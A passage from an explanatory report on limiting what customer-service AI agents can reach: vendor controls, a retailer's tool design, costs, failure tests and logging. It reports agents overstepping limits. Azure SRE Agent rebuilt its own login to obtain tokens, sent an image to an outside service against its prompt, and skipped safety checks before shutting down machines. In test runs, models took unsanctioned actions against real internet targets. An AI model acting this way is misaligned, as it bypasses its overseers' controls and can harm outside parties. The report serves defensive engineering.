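1. The agent asks for her email address, and a Salesforce program sends a code to it.
2. She types the code into the chat. A second program checks it and stores the number of her customer record in a variable.
3. The order tool takes the order number from the conversation and the customer number from that variable.
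4. The tool fetches this customer's orders and looks for 48213 among them.

If the customer asks for a stranger's order, the last step finds nothing. This protection works only if neither the customer nor the model can set the variable, so Salesforce tells developers to switch off user input for it. Ozil (2025) explains in *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* that the administrator adds the verification steps from a library, then sets a filter that keeps private tools off until the customer passes. In its training material, Salesforce counts refund requests among the private tools.

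In 2026, Salesforce made user mode the default for database operations in code written for version 67.0 of its programming interface, so these operations obey the permissions of whoever is running the code. On a public assistant, the agent runs the code, so restricting the permissions of the agent's account is now more effective. This helps a little, but it still doesn't separate one customer from another.

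Intercom's assistant, Fin, reaches the operator's systems through data connectors. Intercom "strongly" recommends that operators authenticate visitors to the chat window but doesn't require it, and it warns that without authentication a malicious visitor might trigger connectors. Chat-window authentication doesn't cover other channels, such as email, which need a separate check. Intercom added two more controls in May 2025. Fin can email the customer a one-time passcode before a connector reads or changes anything, and a connector can pass the customer's own token to the operator's system.

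Intercom warns that if a connector finds the account by a customer number stored in the visitor's profile, the visitor may be able to change that number through the chat window unless the operator switches on a setting that prevents it. If Fin collects the number in conversation, the visitor can give someone else's, and there is a small chance that Fin makes one up. For both of these conversation risks, Intercom advises operators to check on their own server that the user is allowed to see the data. The server is the right place for the check, but a shop that rents an assistant because it has no developers may have nobody to write it.

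Operators who copy an example from a platform's documentation may also copy a weakness. Zendesk's *What is a custom integration?* describes a tool that changes a delivery address once the visitor has given an email address and an order reference "as authentication". Anyone who has seen the order confirmation probably has both, and could redirect the parcel. Salesforce also allows an email address plus a private detail, but only for tools that aren't sensitive enough to need a code. Zendesk supports API keys, OAuth 2.0 and several other methods for connecting to the operator's system, but these mainly prove that a request came from Zendesk, so the operator still has to check who is in the chat.

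Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for large companies, publishes less detail. In *Trust and reliability*, Sierra describes its agents' access to company records as "deterministic and controlled" and says it keeps card details in a separate payment system that the models never access. A buyer should ask Sierra which program checks that an order belongs to the customer.

Defaults can also depend on when the operator installed the product. ServiceNow, whose example agent let an outsider create an administrator account, now refuses access to agents that have no explicit access list. According to ServiceNow's *Deny-by-default ACL configuration*, this applies to freshly reset installations, so a company with an older one should check its settings. Salesforce's Winter '27 release switches on Agentforce for every customer with access to it, according to Semjonova's *Salesforce to Auto-Enable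 Agentforce in Winter ‘27*, so some administrators will have an agent product available before they have thought about what it may reach.

### Building on a cloud provider's suite

Amazon sells AgentCore as separate services, including ones for running the agent, identity, memory, a gateway and code execution. When a customer sends a request, the runtime checks her login token and issues another that binds her identity to the agent's. Since April 2026, AgentCore can exchange her token for a narrower one for a single outside system, and she doesn't have to approve each system separately. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) confirms that the new token carries both identities. An operator on AWS can therefore buy the combined identity that the retailer needs for order lookups. The operator still has to write the Cedar rules, attach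 the policy engine in enforcing mode, create the database roles and add a user filter to document searches.

Swisscom, the largest Swiss telecoms company, used AgentCore's runtime, identity and memory services for two consumer-facing projects, one of which produces personalised sales pitches. ZenML's *Enterprise Agentic AI for Customer Support and Sales Using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2025) lists secure authentication between departments and Swiss data-protection law among the difficulties. The bank Citizens also runs agents on AgentCore. Its agents can access tools only through governed interfaces, and it has a central audit log. This account comes from Infosys, a consultancy, and concerns enterprise workflows, so it is weaker evidence about public assistants.

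Microsoft and Google sell similar collections of controls. Microsoft's includes Entra, Azure AI Search and Purview, and Google's includes managed sandboxes. Buying everything from one provider saves integration work, but the operator still has to check each service's defaults separately.

### Assembling open-source parts

A company with a website has usually already written many of the necessary checks. Tern, which makes software for travel advisors, reuses them. Its web application uses Pundit, an open-source authorization library, to control what each user may do. Tern's *Building the Travel Advisor's Agent* explains that the agent's tools go through the same Pundit rules, so the agent can't do anything for an advisor that the advisor couldn't do in the application. Tern's users are professionals with accounts, but a shop could do the same for its customers. Its website must already stop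 one customer from opening another's order page, and the lookup tool can call the same code.

Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing applications, goes further and argues that "sandbox" means little for an agent built to do specific jobs. It says most of such an agent's tools are ordinary web services, which a company can secure with the logins, firewalls and rate limits it already uses, and only generated code needs a real sandbox. That holds for four of the retailer's five tools. But Octopus Deploy sets aside the risk that the model's output manipulates a person, on the grounds that people don't typically read what a shared agent produces. Customers do read what a public assistant writes, so the retailer also has to clean replies and restrict links.

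The rest of the stack could be Kuadrant's gateway with rules in Open Policy Agent, PostgreSQL with row-level security, and gVisor under Kubernetes Agent Sandbox. The retailer could replace any one of these without changing suppliers for the others, but it would have to install security updates for all of them.

Older systems may not support this design. Workato's *Verified user access* notes that its tools can act with the end user's permissions only if the target system supports OAuth 2.0. If the retailer's warehouse software accepts only an API key, the retailer has to go back to using a service account for that system. Portkey's *Enterprise MCP access control* warns that when teams share one set of tools, a tool meant for internal maintenance can become visible to a customer-facing agent. Portkey sells a gateway that addresses this, but the retailer can also avoid the problem by giving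 the public assistant its own MCP server with five tools.

| Arrangement | Who sets permissions | On by default | What the operator adds | What ties it to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service platform | An administrator, in the platform's settings | Varies; Agentforce reaches no data until an administrator grants access, while Intercom leaves visitor authentication optional | Customer verification and an ownership check behind each tool | Conversation designs, verification steps and tool settings |
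| Cloud suite | Developers and cloud administrators | Varies by service | Access rules, database roles, filters on document searches | Identity and runtime services; Cedar rules are easier to move |
| Open-source parts | The operator's own developers | Very little; MCP authorization is optional and Agent Sandbox accepts plain containers | Nearly everything, including updates | Little, though the operator depends on the people who built it |

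### A year of running Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. Its users are engineers with known roles rather than the public, and it has far more power over computers than a shop's assistant should have. It is relevant here because two of the Microsoft engineers behind it, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, gave a candid account of its mistakes in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026).

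Four incidents changed the design, and no attacker was involved in any of them:

- The agent's short-lived GitHub token expired during a test. The agent read its own orchestrator's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for reuse.
- Someone asked it to interpret a screenshot, and it had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the internet and uploaded the test image there, although its prompt forbade this.
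- It found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in its findings, and stored it in memory with a note never to use it.
- It had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead.

Microsoft at first kept the orchestrator, the credentials and the model's code on one machine. It found that checks inside that machine weren't enough, because code running beside a check can read, alter or bypass it. Its engineers moved the model's code and tools into a microVM for each agent, with outbound connections blocked by default, and left the orchestrator outside.

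They then also removed the credentials, using a strict form of credential injection. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, whereas in the retailer's payment example any request that matches the rule gets the key. But a password can also arrive as ordinary data, in a log or a configuration file, as it did in the third incident. Microsoft is testing a filter, so far only internally, that removes such secrets before the model reads them.

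Because a whole team shares the agent, the engineers also made the tools, memory and credentials in each session depend on the user's role. Nothing the agent does can widen that user's authority. A user with few rights can't change the shared memory in a way that later affects how the agent behaves in an administrator's session.

The fourth incident is the hardest to prevent this way, since the agent had valid access and used it wrongly. In production, Microsoft lets the agent read freely, requires human approval before any change, and forbids it to delete anything. The engineers consider this safe but crude, because restarting a test machine needs the same approval as shutting down a critical one. They are building a separate guard that weighs the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and would keep human review for when the target is critical or the evidence is weak. It is unclear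 how far they have got, because the account lists approval of every change as the current rule but also describes the agent taking low-risk actions by itself.

Microsoft's product documentation shows why an operator should also check the settings. By default, the agent's permission level is read-only, but its network setting is "Unrestricted", a mode that Microsoft recommends only for short-lived tests without sensitive data. This doesn't fit well with the blocked connections described in the article. The two may describe different versions or parts of the product, but a customer who read only the article could be wrong about what its own agent can contact.

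Microsoft's engineers also report gaps they closed recently. The agent could still carry out a blocked action through a different execution channel, and an MCP server could quietly extend what its tools did after an administrator had approved it. Microsoft had little reason to invent these failures, so the account is good evidence that they happen. It is weaker evidence of how much the new layers help, because it gives no count of incidents before and after the redesign.

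The shutdown incident is most relevant to the retailer. If its delivery records are unavailable when a customer reports a missing parcel, the assistant may request the refund on the assumption that such claims are usually honest. Intercom similarly warns that, in scripted procedures, Fin may stop or give an unsupported answer if a connector fails and the operator hasn't written instructions for that case. Instructions are fine for deciding what to tell the customer, but the refund server should refuse any refund when it can't confirm the facts, and pass the case to staff.

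### Two banks and a travel company

Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank with about 23 million customers, began by using agents for tasks it considers low-risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports a June 2026 talk in which the bank's security staff said they keep all agents in one internal catalogue. An agent goes live only when everyone accountable for it is satisfied. Lloyds signs its tools, so an agent can call only the approved ones and can't create more. The bank hasn't decided how to give agents identities, which its director of security engineering called the biggest question in the field. It uses several suppliers' tools while it waits for standards.

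One of Lloyds' projects is a chatbot that explains investing to beginners without discussing anyone's portfolio or giving regulated financial advice. ZenML's *Building an Agentic Financial Guidance Chatbot from Deterministic Foundations* (2026), a summary of a talk by the team, describes how the developers first relied on what Google's Gemini model already knew. When asked the same question three times, the chatbot could give a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. The team eventually wrote and reviewed every piece of information the chatbot gives out, much as the retailer would fill its public store.

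The narrow scope made the chatbot annoying because it kept telling people that a subject was outside its remit. The team therefore added a middle category of topics that the chatbot can acknowledge without really answering. Lloyds first tried the chatbot on employees, in an employee-only version of its app, and planned to offer it to customers later in 2026.

Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) describes a Lloyds financial assistant that can plan and carry out transactions, which the bank tested on staff first. The assistant turns customers' questions about their transactions into code, according to Fintech News Switzerland. A bank that allows this needs row-level security in its database.

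Fifth Third, an American bank, has started with a navigational aid that gets customers to what they need in fewer steps (Crosman, 2026, *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app*). If such an assistant only opens the right screen, the app's existing login and confirmation steps still protect everything behind it. A shop could launch the same kind of assistant with almost none of the controls described so far.

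The travel company Engine has given its Agentforce assistant more power. It can recognise a cancellation request, cancel the booking and send a confirmation without a member of staff. This account comes from a customer success story published by Salesforce, which is unlikely to mention mistakes such as wrongly cancelled bookings. But it does show that some companies already let a customer-facing model make changes that matter.

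### How common are these controls?

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies still run agents on borrowed or shared identities. The most useful one comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. SecurityBrief US reports that 228 IT and security professionals answered it online, and that Aembit, which sells access management for software, paid for it and helped write the questions. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that more than half of the organisations use identities that belong to the agent's program, 43% use shared or generic service accounts, and 31% sometimes let agents run under a person's identity. The figures total well over 100%, so many companies evidently do more than one of these.

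Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports that 74% of respondents to the same survey agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, and 22% apply their access rules to agents "very consistently". With a sample of 228, the 43% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points even if the sample were random. According to the press release, 68% can't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, but Security Point Break gives the wording as "very clearly", so the 68% may include people who can tell them apart fairly well.

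The alliance's other surveys have similar sponsors. One for Strata Identity (2026), which sells identity software, had more than 285 respondents, of whom 44% use static API keys for their agents and 21% keep a real-time inventory of their agents. Okta, which also sells identity software, surveyed over 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Fewer than half could confidently say what their agents can access.

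Incident figures vary too much to rely on. In a survey commissioned by Token Security, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 65% of organisations had "AI agent-related incidents" within a year. In another Alliance survey, 47% had a "security incident involving an AI agent". The first survey's broader wording and the choice of respondents may each explain part of the gap.

None of these figures covers gateways or sandboxes, so it is unclear how many companies use them. The surveys also count agents of every kind, so they don't show whether companies that share one account among their internal agents are stricter with public-facing ones.

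### A complete design for the retailer

The retailer already has a website with customer logins and an order database, so it should build the order and refund checks into its own servers. The checks then apply whether the assistant comes from Intercom, runs on AWS or uses open-source software, and the retailer won't have to rewrite them if it changes supplier.

| Tool | Identity | Data limit | Call rule | Isolation | Approval |
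|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search help pages | None; open to anonymous visitors | Public store of approved pages, without reviews | Read only, with a cap on searches per visitor | Credentials that open only this store | None |
| Look up an order | Customer's and agent's | Her own orders; items, price and status, but no home address, gift message or fraud score | The model supplies only an order number | Server accepts calls only from the gateway | None |
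| Request a refund | Customer's and agent's; a separate program has the right to pay | Price, age and earlier refunds come from the order database | Her own order, at most 90 days old, total refunds no higher than the price paid | Payment key stays on the refund server | Staff, above $400 |
| Email a customer | Customer's and agent's | Address comes from her account and never reaches the model | Fixed templates, with no links written by the model | Email server accepts calls only from this tool | None |
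| Run code | None, and no credentials | One customer's file, for one session | Caps on time and memory | gVisor or a microVM, with no network access | None |

The $400 threshold comes from the earlier estimate of when staff review pays for itself, and it replaces the $200 limit in the Cedar example. Refunds of up to $400 go through automatically if they pass the other rules. The table leaves out the chat window because it isn't a tool, but its replies still need to be cleaned and its conversation history kept on the server.

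Suppose a customer with a broken $90 lamp logs in and asks for her money back. The orchestrator attaches her token and the agent's, and the lookup returns her order without her address. The model judges from her description that the lamp broke in transit and requests a $90 refund. The refund server checks the order's owner, age and price and any earlier refunds, then pays. If she lies about the damage, she probably gets $90 she isn't owed. The retailer accepts that loss, as it would with a human support worker, but it can send a customer's fourth refund request in a month to staff.

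Before customers use the assistant, the retailer should copy Lloyds and let its employees try it on their own orders.

A small shop with no developers can't build all these controls. It would do better to rent an assistant that answers from public help pages and looks up orders after the customer enters an emailed code, provided the platform limits the lookup to that customer's orders. Staff can handle refunds.

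### Delay, cost and lost usefulness

Customers won't notice most of the automatic checks, because the model takes far longer to respond. The delays that matter occur when a person has to act. A customer might take half a minute to fetch a code from their mailbox, and a refund that waits for staff could take until the next morning.

Interrupted customers also account for most of the running cost. The estimate below assumes a million conversations a month and $5 for each one that staff take over. It reuses the earlier assumptions that the screening model wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations and that each refund review costs $4. The other inputs are guesses that an operator should replace with its own figures.

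| Source of cost | Assumption | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Running the screening model | A tenth of a cent per conversation | $1,000 |
| Reviewing large refunds | 30,000 refund requests, 5% of them above $400 | $6,000 |
| Customers who give up on the emailed code | 100,000 customers need one and 5% turn to staff instead | $25,000 |
| False alarms from the screen | About 10,000 conversations go to staff | $50,000 |

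If these guesses are right, the screen's mistakes cost 50 times as much as running it. The retailer could screen only conversations that reach the refund or email tool, since those that use only public help pages put little at risk. If 5% of conversations reach either tool, false alarms fall to about 500 and cost $2,500. Staff review is affordable because it is rare, whereas reviewing all 30,000 refund requests would cost $120,000 a month.

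These controls also limit what the assistant can do for customers. It can't tell a shopper what other buyers complain about, because its search index excludes reviews. It can't write freely to a lamp's maker about a spare part, and a guest buyer has to open an emailed link before seeing an order. The retailer can restore some of this with narrow additions. For example, the orchestrator can put a customer's order history into the sandbox as a file and let the model's code add up how much she spent on garden tools last year. Each addition restores one useful answer, and someone has to design and maintain it.

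## How can an operator tell whether the limits hold?

Even if the retailer writes every rule in this design correctly, the rules may still not be enforced. If a missing comma makes the refund server skip its rule file, refunds go through as usual. Customers complain when a rule blocks too much, but not when it blocks nothing, so the operator has to look for this kind of failure.

### A policy file that does nothing

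Companies use GitHub's managed settings to control its coding assistant, Copilot, on all their developers' machines. An administrator writes the rules in one file, such as a ban on turning off approval prompts, and each copy of Copilot loads them. On 25 September 2026 GitHub released a validator for these files. GitHub's reason, quoted in the consultancy Convective's guide *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, was that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced."

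Such mistakes are easy to make. In July 2026 two pages of GitHub's documentation contradicted each other about where in the file to put the default model. They also differed on a setting that stops developers from letting the agent act without approval. *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* listed the command-line option that approves all tools among those the setting blocks, but according to *Enterprise managed settings reference*, the option still worked. An administrator could find out which page was right only by testing the settings.

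A valid file may also never reach some machines. GitHub warns that if a company distributes the file itself, any machine that doesn't receive it is unrestricted. Convective therefore advises administrators to start a new session after every change and check which rules the agent has loaded.

Limits can also fail because of the supplier's mistakes. GitHub (2025) fixed an error that had let departments turn on Copilot features without the parent company's permission. To avoid disrupting work, GitHub left those features on wherever a department had already enabled them, so an administrator who heard only about the fix could have wrongly assumed they were off.

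Sometimes a written limit works but covers less than its author thinks. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, as it stood in May 2026, explains that Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands, while the built-in tools for reading and editing files follow a separate permission system. Testing that a shell command can't open a file therefore doesn't show whether the file-reading tool can. Claude Code also merges the company's list of writable folders with any the developer adds, so an operator can't tell from the company's list alone what the agent can change.

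An operator should also find out what happens when a limit can't start. According to GitHub's announcement of a sandbox for the Copilot app (GitHub, 2026), the sandboxed shell stops with an error if the operating system can't apply the rules. By default, Claude Code only shows a warning and carries on.

### Requests that must fail

The retailer needs a set of tests in which the correct result is a refusal. It can create two test customers, Ana and Ben, with invented orders, and try requests like these:

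| Who asks | Request | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | Look up any order | Refused |
| Ana | Look up Ben's order | Refused |
| Ana | Look up her own order with an expired token, or one meant for another server | Refused |
| Ana | Refund $150 on her $90 lamp | Refused |
| Ana | Refund the same lamp twice | Second refund refused |
| Staff member who doesn't review refunds | Approve a $900 refund | Refused |
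| Any program other than the gateway | Call the refund server directly | Refused |

The tester should send these requests directly to the servers, without the model. If the tester types them into the chat, the model may decline to look up Ben's order, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the order server checks ownership. At the 11.5% failure rate that Uppala measured for Claude Haiku 4.5 with a written list, ten attempts through the chat would show no failures about 29% of the time, even if no code enforced the list.

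Each test also needs a matching request that should succeed, such as Ana looking up her own order with a valid token. Otherwise, a crashed server would pass every test.

For the code tool, the tester runs a program in the sandbox to try to open a file from another session, read the orchestrator's credentials, load an outside web page and look up an unlisted domain name. All four attempts should fail. The tester should load the same web page from an ordinary computer at the same time, because the page would also fail to load in the sandbox if the website were down.

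Convective recommends keeping such attempts in a script, since an update can quietly disable a rule that worked at setup. The retailer can run the script before each release and block the release if any forbidden request succeeds. It should also run the script daily on the live system, because a supplier can change a default even when the retailer has changed nothing. For example, Copilot features that a company had left unconfigured, including MCP servers, began to follow the company's global default on 22 October 2026. GitHub also warns that settings can drift when too many people can change them.

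Formal analysis of the rules, such as Cedar Analysis, doesn't replace these tests, because it can't show whether the gateway enforces the rules.

### Planted data and outside testers

A script covers only the leaks its author imagined. To catch others, the retailer can plant markers, which are invented data with no legitimate use. It might add fake customers to the order database, a unique phrase to the internal staff notes, and a fake payment key to the orchestrator's machine. Ordinary software then searches replies, emails and outgoing requests for the markers and raises an alarm if it finds one.

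The number of markers matters when a thief reads only part of the customer table. A thief who copies the whole table will always pick up a fake customer. One who reads 100 records at random has only a 0.1% chance of hitting a fake if there is one among 100,000 records, but a 63% chance if 1% of the records are fake. Markers also miss leaks that the model has paraphrased or translated, and they can't detect a thief who goes after one particular customer.

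The retailer's staff will also tend to test for the problems they worried about when they designed the system. A hired security firm, or a public programme that pays for reports of flaws, brings in people who don't share the staff's assumptions. The retailer should give these testers test accounts, forbid them to open real customers' data, and name a person who will answer their reports. This last step is easy to get wrong, as when Eurostar lost its record of the report about its chatbot.

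A small operator may get little from a bug bounty programme, since skilled researchers prefer large targets. One paid test before launch and another after any major change would probably serve it better.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Repeating a test adds little when ordinary code makes the decision. The ownership check will treat Ana's request for Ben's order the same way every time, so the retailer learns more by testing more kinds of request. The number of trials matters much more for a model or a statistical screen, which can respond differently to the same request each time.

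If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* trials are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

| Clean trials, with no successful attack | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes that bound allows in 1,000 attacks |
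|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

A tester who tries 30 attacks and reports that none worked has ruled out very little. If one of *n* attacks succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials. The retailer has to restart the count after fixing the flaw, or whenever the model provider replaces the model, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

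The formula is also valid only if the test attacks resemble the real ones. Thirty rewordings of the same trick are closer to one trial than to thirty, and a determined attacker will look for something the retailer hasn't tried. The bound is most useful for comparing two versions of a screen on the same attacks, or for showing that a test was too small to support a claim based on it.

### Laboratory tests with the wrong limits

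Some of the most experienced AI testers have also wrongly believed that their limits held. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems were real. But the testers should have been able to discover the connection by trying to reach an outside address before the tests began.

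OpenAI also disclosed problems in its own tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the two companies' disclosures involved sandbox breakouts and agents that reached the open internet to achieve their objectives.

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

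No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox. The testers had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. They had not expected agents to use the connection to act against real people, and no control prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models had 44 clean runs between them, which is weak evidence that they wouldn't do the same. By the 3/*n* rule, their rate could still be almost 7%. Even that upper bound is too low, because the runs weren't independent: one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

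The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the 28th, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Real-time monitoring designed for this exercise might have blocked the actions sooner, but AISI had none. It is now adding some, and its staff must justify internet access for each evaluation.

The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the companies' disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful models. That is harder to believe of AISI, which doesn't sell models. Some of the actions also took place on GitHub, which confirmed to AISI that they broke its terms of service.

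The retailer can't infer from these incidents how often its own assistant will misbehave. AISI used a hard task, which a faulty prompt sometimes made look impossible, and cautions that it doesn't know how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. The retailer's assistant has short tasks, five narrow tools and the developer's usual filters. But it too may use whatever access it has, including for purposes nobody considered. Azure SRE Agent did this on a smaller scale when it uploaded a test image to an outside service. The retailer should therefore test what each tool can do, regardless of its stated purpose.

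### Reconstructing a tool call

AISI worked out what had happened by reviewing the records of all the runs, first with software and then by hand. The retailer will need similar records if, for example, a customer reports that the assistant emailed her order details to a stranger.

| Question | What to record | Program that records it |
|---|---|---|
| Who was asking? | Customer number or "anonymous", and the session | Orchestrator |
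| Which model answered? | Model name, and the versions of its instructions and tools | Orchestrator |
| What had the model received? | Identifiers and versions of the documents and tool results | Orchestrator |
| What did it request? | Tool and arguments | Gateway |
| Why did the call go through? | Version of the rules, the rule that matched, and any staff approval | Gateway |
| What was the result? | Amount paid, or recipient and template | Refund or email server |
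| What did the sandbox try to contact? | Destination, and whether the proxy allowed it | Egress proxy |

The orchestrator should give each call a reference number that every other program copies into its own log, or staff will have to match the records by time. The logs should be outside the sandbox, in a place where the agent can add entries but can't change or delete them. They should contain a token's identifier but never the token itself. A model's explanation of why it made a call can't replace these logs, because the model can make one up.

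Large companies can also collect these records centrally. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that in November 2026 GitHub added a way to stream Copilot agents' activity into Microsoft's Agent 365.

Detailed logs reduce customers' privacy. GitHub's managed settings let a company choose whether its Copilot records include the text of prompts and replies, and stop developers from changing that choice. Without the text, the retailer could see that the assistant sent an email but might not be able to tell that a planted instruction caused it. Recording the text gives the retailer a second copy of every address and complaint that customers type, and staff who have no access to the order database might then find the same data by searching the logs.

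The retailer can reasonably keep the records in the table for a year, without the conversation, and keep the full conversation for a much shorter time in a store that few people can open. The shorter period still has to be long enough to cover attacks that go unnoticed for weeks. Meta took more than six weeks to notice the flaw in its Instagram assistant, so a 30-day limit would have lost the conversations from the first two weeks of the attack. Keeping conversations for 90 days would have preserved them all. The retailer can also record which version of a help page the model received instead of copying the page, and delete payment details before saving anything.

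### What standards and the law ask for

OWASP publishes voluntary guidance on these risks. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, lists the main dangers that developers of agents should address, including tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and unexpected code execution. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications* gives more specific advice, which matches much of the retailer's design. It recommends providing few, narrow tools, running them with the user's own permissions, and having the system that receives a request decide whether to allow it, without relying on the model.

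In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper asking companies how they should identify agents, grant and withdraw their permissions, and trace an agent's actions back to a person. The centre also proposed a demonstration project using existing standards such as OAuth. The paper imposes no duties on private companies, but a retailer that sends both the customer's and the agent's identity with each call can already answer several of its questions.

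The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a chatbot that handles personal data just as it does to any other system. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, and the measures it lists include regularly testing whether that security works. Tests confirming that forbidden actions fail can therefore also serve as legal evidence. The GDPR also requires that logs contain no more personal data than necessary and that the data be kept no longer than necessary.

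The retailer still has these duties if it rents the assistant from a supplier. It normally decides why and how the assistant uses customers' data, which makes it responsible under the GDPR. It needs a contract that obliges the supplier to protect the data and help with breaches. Before signing, it should ask whether and how quickly it will get the supplier's logs.

The GDPR gives a company 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice must describe the kinds of data involved and, where possible, roughly how many people the breach affects. A retailer with poor logs may have to report every customer whose data the assistant could reach as affected. American states have their own notification laws, under which Meta reported the Instagram breach.
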